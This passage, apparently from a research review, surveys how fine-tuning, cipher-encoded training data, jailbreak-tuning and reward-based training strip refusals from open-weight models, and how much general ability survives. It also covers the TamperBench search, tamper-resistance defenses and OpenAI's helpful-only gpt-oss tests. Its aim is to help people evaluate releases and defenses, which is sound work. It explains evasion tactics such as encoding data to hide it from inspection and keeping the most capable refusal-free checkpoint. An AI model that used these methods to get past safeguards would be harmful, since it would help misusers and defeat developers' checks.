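| Yang and colleagues | Examples | Share of harmful questions answered | TruthfulQA |
| Qi and colleagues | Examples, passes | Share of top harmfulness scores | None |
| Zhan and colleagues | Examples | Expert judgment of replies | None |
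| Hossain and colleagues, *SafeTuneBed* | Harmful share | Replies without refusal phrases | MMLU and MT-Bench |
| *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* | Total examples | Share of answers classed as harmful | The trained task |
| *RefusalGuard* | Length of training | Success rate of harmful requests | None |
| Zloczower and colleagues | Length of training | StrongREJECT | General ability |

Only two of the seven studies tracked general ability with standard tests at each dose, and they varied different things. One used mixtures with ordinary data on a single model from 2023, and the other mostly studied models built to resist tampering. The newer *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) extended some runs to more than three times their usual length to see whether the loss of safety persisted, but it makes no claim about usefulness beyond what it tested. Nobody appears to have published curves for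 answer quality with correctness checked at each dose.

### Stopping too early and training too long

An evaluator who stops early may credit a model with protection that it doesn't have. In the series from *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, most refusals survived fine-tuning on 1,000 examples but not on 2,500. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses, and at the highest learning rate every defended version of Llama 3.1 8B ended within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness. There were exceptions, including one defense that kept another model's harmfulness low at every checkpoint.

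One recommended check, taken from earlier research on attacks against machine learning systems, is to plot the attack's success against its length and confirm that doubling the length doesn't increase success. *Beyond Average Safety* trains for many passes for a similar reason, so that its defenses face sustained exposure to harmful data.

Training for longer creates the opposite problem if the evaluator looks only at the final model. In the hypothetical example above, an evaluator who stopped after 10 updates would find that half the refusals remained, and one who stopped after 40 would find that removing them lowered the mathematics score by eight points. Both would underestimate the model available after 20 updates, which complies with 99.3% of requests and has lost only four points. Hossain and colleagues found in *TamperBench* that ability collapsed when they optimized for harmfulness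 alone. Treating that collapse as the loss required to remove refusals would be an extreme case of the second evaluator's mistake.

Someone who wants a useful model without refusals can save copies during training and keep the best one. An evaluator assessing a release should therefore check copies from the whole run and find the most capable one that has lost most of its refusals. This also makes comparisons between datasets fairer. If two datasets remove refusals at different speeds, testing both after the same number of examples may compare a model that still refuses with one that has trained for too long.

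Picking the best checkpoint also biases its score upward. Suppose 21 checkpoints have the same true ability and each measured score has an independent error of two points. The highest score would then be nearly four points too high on average. The bias would usually be smaller than this because the checkpoints answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes, but it is still as large as some of the losses these studies report. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new questions would remove the bias.

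## Evidence on encoded training data

Fine-tuning on encoded data can remove a model's refusals while hiding the data's content from anyone inspecting it. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as an established threat to commercial fine-tuning services. Most of the evidence on how much ability the model keeps comes from experiments unrelated to refusals.

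### Why encoding should reduce ability

A model trained on encoded safety-removal data has to learn to read and write the code as well as to comply. Encoded text is very unlike what the model would normally write, so the distribution mismatch should be severe, and the training may cause more forgetting than training on plain data.

Even a model that has learned the code well will make occasional mistakes with it, and these add up over a long answer. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and each step survives encoding with probability 0.98. The chance that all ten survive is

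$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

A model that always solved the problem in plain text would now fail 18% of the time, or 64% of the time with 50 steps.

The loss also depends on where the model does its reasoning. Let r be the chance that it reads the question correctly, s the chance that each encoded step survives, and n the number of steps. The share of its accuracy that remains is

$$\text{share retained} = r \times s^{n}$$

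If r is 0.95, a model that decodes the question and then reasons in plain text loses 5%. If it instead writes all ten reasoning steps in encoded text, with s at 0.98, it loses 22%.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the answer. Models sometimes correct their mistakes, and a misspelled word may do no harm. But a model that has learned the code incorrectly may get every step wrong at once.

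### Reading a code and reasoning in it

In early 2025, most models were poor at reading codes. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) showed models three examples of a code and asked them to decode a new passage. It used 262 passages and nine codes. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decoded 45.1% of the passages exactly, and OpenAI's o1 decoded 40.6%. Eleven of the 16 models in the main results scored below 10%. Claude's score ranged from 1.9% to 83.2%, depending on the code.

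Exact decoding is a strict test. The passages averaged 134 characters, so a model with an independent 99.4% chance of getting each character right would decode only about 45% of them perfectly. It could still understand nearly all of them well enough to answer a question.

Reasoning in a code seems to be harder than reading it. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo, Sleight and Roger, which found that models struggled to reason in ciphered text even when they could translate the same cipher accurately.

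Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *RASHID*, found a similar gap between reading and writing. They disguised text in ten languages and gave GPT-5.1 word lists, sample translations and notes on grammar, but not the key. These aids helped it translate the disguised text into English, though only 11.9% of the translations scored better than the worst possible mark. The aids hardly helped it translate English into the disguised text, where the figure was 1%. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, GPT-5.1 did best when it translated the question into English before answering, but still scored far lower than on the undisguised versions.

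Experiments with ordinary languages measure how much accuracy models lose when they write out their reasoning in a less familiar form. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models in 11 languages. When only told which language to reason in, the models often switched to English or Chinese. When the researchers started the reasoning for them in the requested language, the models kept to it much more reliably. The table shows how accuracy changed for the two largest models, each with 32 billion parameters.

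| Test | Distilled-R1 | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 25.5% → 17.0% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 40.3% → 33.4% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 70.2% → 71.7% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

Both models lost about a third of their accuracy on competition mathematics but little or none on grade-school problems, which fits the idea that errors accumulate over long chains of reasoning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) offers further evidence that the form of the reasoning matters. When researchers translated a model's Swahili or Telugu reasoning into English and gave it back to the model, accuracy usually rose, even though the meaning was the same.

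The models' original training included all these languages, but a new code would be unfamiliar to them. A code could therefore cause a larger loss, at least until the model had been trained to use it.

### Translated questions in *The Jailbreak Tax*

Nikolić and colleagues, who made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, also tried to get past the refusals by translating the questions into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili. On the hardest of five levels of competition mathematics, translation reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 44.5% to below about 27%, a relative drop of more than 40%.

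The instruction to refuse probably didn't cause the loss. When the researchers countered it with another instruction, the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics and biology questions didn't change.

Two of their other findings complicate the idea that errors simply accumulate with each step. Across the methods they tested for getting past refusals, harder mathematics did not consistently bring a larger relative loss. Harder problems probably tend to take more steps, though not always, so accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation. The losses were also similar in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

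Translating a prompt is only an analogy to training on encoded data, because translation leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training could reduce the performance loss by giving the model practice with the code, or increase it by causing forgetting. Translation can also distort a question before it reaches the model, while a reversible code preserves all the information.

### Training on altered text

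Malu, Malu and Sarawagi (2026), in *Training with Ciphers to Enhance In-Context Terminology Learning*, provide a closer parallel because they changed the training data. They trained small models to translate rare words by copying them from examples in the prompt. In one comparison, they trained some models on ordinary text and others on text with certain rare words scrambled, then tested all of them on ordinary text.

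The models trained on scrambled words copied rare terms better but translated worse overall. On a standard quality scale that runs to about 100, scores fell by 0.25 to 1.15 points in four of the five combinations of model and language. In the fifth, Tamil to English, the score fell from 72.0 to 66.7. Each figure averages three training runs, and the Tamil drop is far larger than the variation between runs.

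The loss in Tamil shows up only in comparison with the models trained on ordinary text. The original model scored 64.6, so comparing scores before and after training would have shown an improvement of about two points. The training taught the model to translate, but the scrambled words reduced the gain. Since only some words were scrambled, the experiment may understate the effect of encoding whole answers. It also measured only the skill being taught, not unrelated abilities such as mathematics.

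A model can remain less accurate when using an unfamiliar form, even after training on it. Qi, Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 or 250 worked mathematics solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Even 100 examples made it much more likely to reason in the requested language, but its accuracy remained lower.

### The four scores needed to find the source of a loss

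A model might do badly after encoded training because the training damaged its general ability or because it processes the code poorly. To tell which, an evaluator has to test the original and the fine-tuned model on the same questions, in both plain and encoded text.

| Percentage correct | Plain text | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 20 |
| Fine-tuned model | 74 | 55 |

The fine-tuned model, working in code, scores 25 points below the original working in plain text. That loss splits into two parts:

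$$80 - 55 = (80 - 74) + (74 - 55) = 6 + 19$$

After training, the model scores six points lower in plain text because of forgetting, and another 19 points lower when it uses the code. Before training, using the code lowered its score by 60 points, so the model has learned to use the code much better. If a score is missing, one of these conclusions can't be drawn, and which one depends on the score.

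| Missing score | What the evaluator can't determine |
|---|---|
| Original model, plain text | Whether training reduced general ability |
| Original model, encoded text | Whether the model learned the code during training or could already use it |
| Fine-tuned model, plain text | How much of the loss comes from forgetting and how much from the code |
| Fine-tuned model, encoded text | How useful the model is when it works in code |

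Without the fine-tuned model's plain-text score, for example, forgetting could account for 24 points of the same 25-point loss and the code for one. The difference matters when assessing risk because forgetting would also weaken the model's plain-text answers, while the loss from the code would disappear whenever the model worked in plain text.

The test questions have to be harmless unless a helpful-only model is available as the baseline. Evaluators should count unreadable replies separately from wrong answers, because an encoding mistake can hide a correct answer.

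None of these studies reports all four scores for a model that lost its refusals through encoded training. Even all four wouldn't show that encoding caused the forgetting, since plain training data might have caused just as much. Showing that would also require a model trained on an unencoded version of the same data, like the comparison models Malu and colleagues used.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

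Newer models lose much less accuracy when they answer disguised short questions. Zhu and colleagues tested Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice biology and science questions, first in plain text and then under 28 methods of getting past safeguards, 19 of which used ciphers. The table compares the weakest model with the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 at its longest reasoning setting. The second figure in each pair is the average over all 28 methods.

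| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Loss | Opus 4.6 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| Biology knowledge | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| Virology | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| DNA cloning problems | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |

(Losses are relative to the plain-text score.)

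Ciphers alone probably caused larger losses than these averages show, because the other nine methods generally did less damage. If those nine had caused no loss, Opus 4.6's average loss of 7.7% would mean an average loss of about 11% with the 19 ciphers, still far below Haiku's overall 33.1%.

Much of the improvement seems to come from better decoding of the ciphers. In transcripts from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found that decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79). Claude Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. This may explain why Zhu and colleagues found an advantage for more capable models and Nikolić and colleagues did not. The Llama models differed mainly in size, while the Claude models also came from different generations, and the best result used much longer reasoning.

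Opus 4.6 still lost a quarter of its accuracy on the cloning problems, which require several steps of reasoning but are also long. The encoding methods typically added nearly 16,000 tokens to each cloning problem, compared with about 2,200 or fewer on the other tests. Across the 28 methods, those that added more tokens generally caused larger losses (rank correlation 0.69), so length could explain part of the drop. Judging from the plain-text scores, the test also appears to have had only 33 questions, which would make its results less precise.

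Encoding reduced performance more on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 on 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work. It scored 58.6% in plain text. Under nine of the encoding methods, five of them ciphers, it lost an average of 40% of that score, compared with 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice tests. The researchers call this result preliminary. The model kept reverting to plain text, and on average only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns stayed encoded, depending on the method. Its score might have fallen further if it had worked entirely in code.

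Unfamiliar codes can also keep a model from using knowledge it has. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 could name 64% of 127 languages from plain samples but none from enciphered ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna named 3% to 4% of the enciphered languages, all of them well-known European ones. The models learned a little from the enciphered text. Gemma 4's accuracy on questions about the languages' grammar rose by 2.8 points when the number of sentences with English translations increased from 16 to 128. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may lose less accuracy on encoded text.

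## Systematic searches across models and data types

When fine-tuning damages a model, the training settings may contribute as much as the data. Most experiments try only a few combinations of settings for each dataset, so a dataset can look damaging because its settings were badly chosen. Conversely, each report that helpfulness was preserved relies on a single recipe, which may have worked unusually well. A systematic search tries many settings for every dataset and compares the best results.

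In *TamperBench* (February 2026, later revised), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues ran such a search with nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. One reason to tamper with a model instead of only prompting it is that prompting gives only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, as Che, Casper and colleagues point out in *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities* (2025).

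### How the search worked

Sixteen of the models are ordinary releases: Qwen3 at four sizes, Llama 3 at three sizes and Mistral 7B, each as both a chat model and a base model (the version before the developer trains it as an assistant). The other five are copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model that researchers hardened against tampering.

Eight of the nine kinds of tampering are forms of fine-tuning. Four of them apply either full fine-tuning or LoRA to either harmful question-answer pairs or harmless text. A fifth uses harmful pairs in French. The other three are types of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful requests combined with wording typical of jailbreak prompts. The ninth kind, an embedding attack, uses no training examples and instead alters the model's internal representation of a prompt while the model is running. Its effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion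 parameters was comparatively mild.

For each pairing of a model with a form of fine-tuning, a search program ran 40 trials with different settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training. It used the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for later ones. The full set of trials comes to 21 × 8 × 40 = 6,720 fine-tuned models. Hossain and colleagues scored each model for harmfulness with StrongREJECT and for general ability with MMLU-Pro.

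### The limit on lost ability

A tampered model counted in the main results only if it lost no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score. Among the trials that met this condition, Hossain and colleagues picked the most harmful:

$$\text{choose the trial } i \text{ with the highest } H_i, \text{ provided that } M_i \geq 0.9 \, M_0$$

H is the StrongREJECT score, and M₀ and M are the MMLU-Pro scores before and after tampering. Suppose M₀ is 59% and three trials give these results.

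| Trial | Harmfulness | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 58% |
| B | 0.82 | 54% |
| C | 0.90 | 18% |

The limit is 53.1%, so the rule picks trial B. Without a limit it would pick C.

They imposed the limit because a realistic misuser wants a model that is both willing and competent. StrongREJECT can give a high score to a fluent answer from a model that has lost most of its ability, but such a model would probably be of little practical help. Some real results resemble trial C. For example, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%, a relative loss of about 69%. In the first version of the study, one hardened Llama model fell from 40% to zero.

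The choice of 10% is somewhat arbitrary, so the first version also used a limit of 20%. Harmfulness rose by at least another 0.10 for the Qwen3 chat models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and for one hardened Llama. For those models, some of the available harmfulness did require a loss of ability, at least with the settings tested.

The rule selects the most harmful model within the limit, even if another model keeps more ability. In the example, trial A loses only one point and may already have lost most of its refusals, but the rule selects B. An 8% drop in a reported model's score is therefore not evidence that removing refusals has to lower the score by 8%.

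### Results within the limit

All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. In the first version, where the harmful datasets were smaller, the lowest worst-case score was 0.68. A misuser needs only one attack to succeed, so this is strong evidence that refusals gave none of these models much protection, and that removing them did not require a large loss on MMLU-Pro.

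How high these scores are depends on the grader, however. The main results use GPT-4o-mini, but Hossain and colleagues also used a smaller model trained to predict the overall score. In the first version, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.74 across the malicious kinds of tampering when graded by GPT-4o-mini and 0.57 when graded by the smaller model. The comparisons between chat and base models mostly came out the same way with both graders, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

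Dividing the average score by the share of requests that a model answered gives the approximate quality of its answers, as the grader judged them. In the later version, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84 and refused 10% of harmful requests, while Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and refused 12%. Their answer quality was therefore about

$$\frac{0.84}{1 - 0.10} \approx 0.93 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.76}{1 - 0.12} \approx 0.86$$

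The smaller model was almost as willing as the larger one but wrote worse answers. Its lower score could easily pass for resistance to tampering. (Nobody checked whether the answers were correct.)

Instruction training also seems to affect answer quality. After tampering, the chat and base versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 both refused 10% of the time, and the chat version's answers were very slightly more specific and convincing. At 1 billion parameters the gap in specificity was larger, with the chat version scoring 4.71 and the base version 4.33 on a scale of 1 to 5. The Qwen3 chat models, however, gave less specific and less convincing answers than the base models.

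Eight of the 21 models are base models, which provide weaker evidence about safety removal. A base model often continues a request instead of answering it, which earns a low harmfulness score without any refusal. Hossain and colleagues read ten replies from each of several models before and after LoRA tampering. Before tampering, the 1-billion-parameter Llama base model answered none of the ten requests and continued the text of nine. Afterwards, eight of its ten replies contained an answer. Much of what that model learned was how to respond to a request at all. But base models can refuse, as Qwen3-4B-Base did four times out of ten before tampering.

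### Harmful, harmless and French data

The two versions of the study used different amounts of data, which affects how far their results can support a comparison of data types.

| Training data | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pairs | 64 examples | 1,350 examples |
| Jailbreak-tuning | 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful | 1,350 examples, all harmful |

In the first version, jailbreak-tuning typically produced the largest increases in harmfulness within the limit, even though only 2% of its data was harmful (100 harmful examples and 4,900 ordinary ones). The ordinary data may have protected the models' abilities and left more room for harmfulness to increase, as the theory of replay would predict. But jailbreak-tuning also had more harmful examples than plain harmful fine-tuning, used different wording and drew on a far larger dataset, and any of these differences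 could explain its advantage.

The number of examples alone made some difference. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model with LoRA on either 64 or 3,000 harmful examples, with 70 trials for each size. At similar levels of ability, the best harmfulness scores were about 0.63 with 64 examples and about 0.70 with 3,000. The researchers caution that the larger dataset may also reduce ability.

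The later version removed this difference by giving every form of fine-tuning 1,350 examples. It also dropped the ordinary data from jailbreak-tuning, since someone who holds a model's weights does not need concealment. That makes the comparison with plain harmful pairs fairer, but leaves the later version without a matched test of whether ordinary data preserves ability.

Harmless data removed fewer refusals. In the first version, Qwen3-8B averaged a harmfulness score of 0.34 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.74 after the malicious kinds. Versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged between 0.41 and 0.62 after harmless fine-tuning. Ability usually fell only slightly. The harmfulness scores include any harmfulness a model had before fine-tuning, which can be considerable. Mistral's chat model scored 0.65 before any tampering, so its worst case of 0.89 is an increase of only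 0.24.

The harmless data in the later version is text from BookCorpus, a collection of novels. Unlike the instruction datasets that most other studies use, novels don't show an assistant complying with requests. If compliant openings are what weakens refusals, training on novels should weaken them less than training on Alpaca or Dolly. *TamperBench*'s results for harmless data therefore may not apply to a customer who fine-tunes a model on ordinary instructions.

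In the first version, fine-tuning on harmful data in other languages was about as effective as direct harmful fine-tuning. For the later version, Hossain and colleagues used a model to translate the same harmful examples into French, which comes closer to changing only one feature of the data. Their description also mentions a harmless half translated from BookCorpus, so the two datasets may differ in more than language. Machine-translated French is presumably further than the originals from what these models would write in reply to an English request, so if distribution mismatch drives forgetting, training on it should reduce general ability more.

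The main results can't test that prediction, because the limit holds every reported model to a loss of 10% or less. Two datasets could reach the same harmfulness within the limit while one reduces the model's ability by 1% and the other by 9%. The results without a limit show the losses, but only for whichever trial was most harmful. In those trials, Qwen3-4B lost about 22 points after multilingual fine-tuning in the first version, and Qwen3-8B lost 41 points after full fine-tuning in the later one. These are different models from different versions of the study, so they don't show that French data does less damage than English.

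The study's clearest comparison is between two training methods, LoRA and full fine-tuning, which used the same harmful pairs in the first version. In 14 of the 21 models, LoRA had an equal or higher harmfulness score and comparable or better ability. The training method therefore affected the trade-off even when the data was the same.

### Selection by search as a confound

Each result in *TamperBench* comes from the best of up to 40 trials, and the best settings can differ between datasets. A difference in results between harmful and harmless data may therefore reflect the settings as well as the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data's composition. It is still often the right comparison for someone assessing a release, because a person misusing the model can also choose settings to suit the data.

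A search can also favor data that is easy to use over data that is equally good. Suppose two datasets can produce equally harmful and capable models, but good settings make up 10% of the search range for one and 2% for the other. With 40 random trials, the chances of finding at least one good combination are

$$1 - 0.90^{40} \approx 0.99 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$$

Nearly half the time, the second dataset would look worse than it is. A program that learns from earlier trials should do better than random choice, but it would still face this problem.

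The program searched for the highest harmfulness score regardless of ability. Hossain and colleagues applied the 10% limit afterwards, to the completed trials. If a dataset's most harmful settings also destroyed ability, the program may have used many of its 40 trials on models that the limit then excluded. A search for the highest harmfulness within the limit could find better trade-offs, so the published scores are lower bounds on what is possible, much as Che and colleagues describe for tests that use only prompts.

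Measurement error has the opposite effect. A model that began at 59% and has a true score of 51% after tampering has lost too much to qualify. It would still score at least 53.1% about 16% of the time on a test of 560 questions, as in the later version, and about 31% of the time on the first version's 140 questions. A rule that picks the most harmful eligible trial will tend to pick such models if greater harmfulness usually comes with greater damage. Retesting on new questions would reveal the error, as it would when picking the best checkpoint from a training run.

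Researchers could learn more about composition from the trials than from the selected winners. They could compare datasets trial by trial at the same settings, or find the smallest loss of ability for each dataset after removing a fixed share of refusals. The second comparison would answer the question that the limit leaves open, because it would show how ability differs between datasets at the same level of compliance.

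*TamperTest* (2026) tracks each model's safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning, not just at the end, and combines them into a single measure of tamper resistance. It measures safety by the error rate on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, so it concerns dangerous knowledge more than refusals. The separate score for general ability matters because a model that had become worse at all multiple-choice questions would also look safer.

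### What an MMLU-Pro limit can miss

The 10% limit protects general ability only as far as MMLU-Pro represents it. To check how well it does, Hossain and colleagues ran other tests on 48 tampered models, made by applying eight kinds of tampering to six models. MMLU-Pro scores had fallen by at least 10% in 28 of them. Scores on four other tests fell as much in 79% to 89% of those cases, but 28 models is a small sample.

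Scores on a set of entry-level programming tasks and a test of hazardous knowledge usually fell along with MMLU-Pro scores, but by less. Scores on LAB-Bench, which tests practical skills in biology research, did not correlate with MMLU-Pro scores. This matters for anyone assessing biological risk, because meeting the MMLU-Pro limit does not indicate whether a model has kept its research skills.

Across the 48 models, the rank correlation between the change in MMLU-Pro and the change in harmfulness was −0.39. Models that became more harmful tended to lose more ability, but harmfulness was a poor predictor of how much ability a model had lost. The correlation pools different models and kinds of tampering, so it doesn't show how much ability any one model loses when its refusals are removed.

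A model's MMLU-Pro score can also fall for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. While checking a defense that rewrites training data to make it more predictable, Hossain and colleagues saw a large drop in the score. The same drop appeared when they trained the model on the original mixture of Alpaca, Dolly and BeaverTails, so the rewriting was not responsible. The model had started repeating the reasoning and answer from one of the worked examples in the test prompt, whatever the question was. The limit would exclude such a model even if it had kept its knowledge, and a slightly different prompt might raise its score enough to meet the limit.

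### Models that had lost ability before tampering

The limit is relative to each model's own performance before tampering, and one of the hardened models started far behind. Llama 3 8B with TAR (tampering attack resistance) scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before tampering, compared with 45% for the unhardened model. TAR is a defense that simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training so that the model learns to withstand it. Its developers had also reported a drop on the older MMLU, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

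Under the 10% rule, a tampered TAR model can score as low as 16.2% and still count as having kept its ability. That score is 64% below the unhardened model's 45%. Before tampering, the TAR model scored only about eight points above guessing, so its score could not fall much further.

TAR made refusals more durable. After malicious tampering, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the unhardened model and 9% to 13% for the other four hardened models. But part of its lower harmfulness score could come from weaker answers. A fair evaluation of such a defense has to report the ability lost in hardening separately from the ability lost in tampering, and measure both against the same original model.

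The search also favored attackers because it tuned the tampering but left the hardened models as released. Hossain and colleagues partly addressed this by tuning two defenses, Booster and a variant of TAR, over 30 trials each. They tested these defenses against a weakened attack, so success would not show that a defense could survive the full search.

### Larger and newer models

*Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, the University of Waterloo's press statement about the study, describes the 21 models as some of the most popular open-weight models. All of them have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the newest family, Qwen3, dates from 2025. Hossain and colleagues' runs with models of 32 and 70 billion parameters were preliminary and too limited to establish how the trade-off changes with size.

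Larger models might keep more of their ability, as they did in the trivia tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, where fine-tuning lowered their ratings less. If so, the results for small models would overstate how much ability a leading open-weight model loses when its refusals are removed. But searching at that scale is expensive, because running 40 trials for each of eight kinds of fine-tuning means training a single model 320 times.

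## Developers' own tests with reward-based training

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI removed the model's refusals using the same system that had trained it, then tested the result. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that the model had kept its abilities. The training used reinforcement learning, so the model learned from its own answers instead of imitating answers from another source.

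### Why developers make helpful-only models

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a set of long biology questions because it refused them, so the score reflects its safety training rather than its knowledge of biology. They criticize other developers for reporting only how often the released version of an open-weight model refuses, since attackers can change that version. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

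Dombrowski and colleagues estimate what a misuser could get from a model as

$$\text{effective capability} = \text{compliance} \times \text{accuracy}$$

Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of dangerous questions but complies with only 5% of requests for them. Its effective capability, the product of the two rates, is 0.04. If training raises compliance to 95% without reducing accuracy, effective capability rises to 0.76. If the same training also lowers accuracy to 50%, the figure is 0.48, and a developer who tested that damaged version would underestimate the risk. In the biology tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, most of the original models scored below 0.05. With refusals removed, effective capability rose with model size.

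The product assumes that a model is equally accurate on the questions it answers and the ones it refuses, which may be wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, found that Claude Opus 4 refused over half of a molecular biology test but outscored an unreleased OpenAI model on the questions it did answer. The OpenAI model refused nothing and scored 56.2%. If refusals had counted as errors, Opus 4 would have scored lower, at under 50%. But the questions Opus 4 answered may have been easier than the ones it refused.

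Even a helpful-only model may hold back. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, says another model graded 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. Some of the transcripts came from a helpful-only version.

### What OpenAI published about gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. They report that refusals fell to near 0% and that, with "mild" tuning of the training settings, this approach can maintain ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. (They also trained versions for particular dangerous subjects, which is a separate question from removing refusals.)

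The evidence is much more detailed for the released model than for the helpful-only version. The benchmark scores below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and are for the highest reasoning setting, without tools.

| Measure | Released model | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of unsafe requests | Scores for each category of harm | Refusals "near 0%", no exact figure |
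| GPQA Diamond | 80.1% | GPQA described as maintained, no score |
| MMLU | 90.0% | No score |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 92.5% | No score |

The claim that the model kept its general ability is therefore an assertion, and the model could still have lost a little. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a single run scoring near 80% has a standard error of almost three points. GPQA is also multiple-choice, and several earlier studies found that such tests can miss damage to written answers. Elsewhere in the paper, Wallace and colleagues say more cautiously that their training "largely" preserved the model's reasoning.

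Outsiders can't measure the missing scores because OpenAI did not release the retrained weights. A new score for the retrained model alone would not be enough, because Wallace and colleagues started from a near-final version of gpt-oss, whose results aren't exactly comparable with those in the model card.

The paper charts the helpful-only version's results on specialist biology and cybersecurity tests. The original model refused often on only one of the biology tests and never on the cybersecurity tests, so most of these comparisons reflect ability more than willingness. The tests cover the subjects that matter most to a risk assessment, but they don't measure whether the model got worse at ordinary writing or following instructions.

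According to the model card, dated August 5, 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biological and chemical risk or in cybersecurity, even after adversarial fine-tuning. OpenAI defines High capability as enough to significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The group was judging one model's dangerous capabilities, so its conclusion does not show that removing refusals does no damage.

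If the retrained model had lost ability, the tests would have understated what a more skillful attacker could achieve, and their conclusion would be too reassuring. Comparing the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks before and after retraining would help rule this out.

Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined an early draft and private details of the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent. Their scrutiny of the design is useful, but they did not repeat the training.

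### How rewards differ from imitation

Reward-based removal needs no example answers. The model writes several answers to each request and a grader scores them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Buncher*, describe a common method that compares each answer with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

R_i is the reward for answer i, and R̄ and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that request. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose a model writes ten answers, and two comply and earn a reward of 1 while eight refuse and earn 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each compliant answer has an A of +2 and each refusal has an A of −0.5. If all ten refuse, their rewards are equal, and the model learns nothing from that request.

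*Token Buncher* defends against reward-based training by teaching a model to vary its responses to harmful requests as little as possible, which leaves few differences for the reward to reinforce. This reduced harmfulness scores after reward-based training by an average of 52.4%.

Many versions of this training also subtract a penalty, β × KL(new‖old), from the reward. For a single request, the ideal solution is then

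$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y) \, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every compliant answer earns the same reward, they all become more likely by the same factor, and their proportions don't change. In the earlier example of plain and ornate prose, the model would go from 5% to 95% compliance and still write 90% of its compliant answers in plain prose. The change would be 2.65 nats, compared with 4.32 when the model also took on another author's style. This is why OpenAI's result fits the theory, and why it agrees with the finding in *RL's Razor* that on-policy training caused less forgetting.

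In practice, most graders score some compliant answers higher than others, so the model's style can drift towards the style that scores highest. The model learns from its own answers, so it doesn't pick up an outside author's mistakes or knowledge, and a reward for compliance doesn't correct the model's own errors.

### Other explanations for OpenAI's result

OpenAI's report doesn't show that learning from its own answers is what protected gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues did not remove refusals from a second copy by imitation for comparison.

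OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, far more than most of the academic studies could spend. They also adjusted the training settings. Hossain and colleagues found in *TamperBench* that these settings have a large effect on how much ability a model loses. gpt-oss-120b is also far larger than most of the models in the academic studies. Dombrowski and colleagues found smaller losses in larger models even with supervised fine-tuning, and refusal ablation hardly affected the quality of replies. gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so another round of similar training may have disturbed it less than it would another model.

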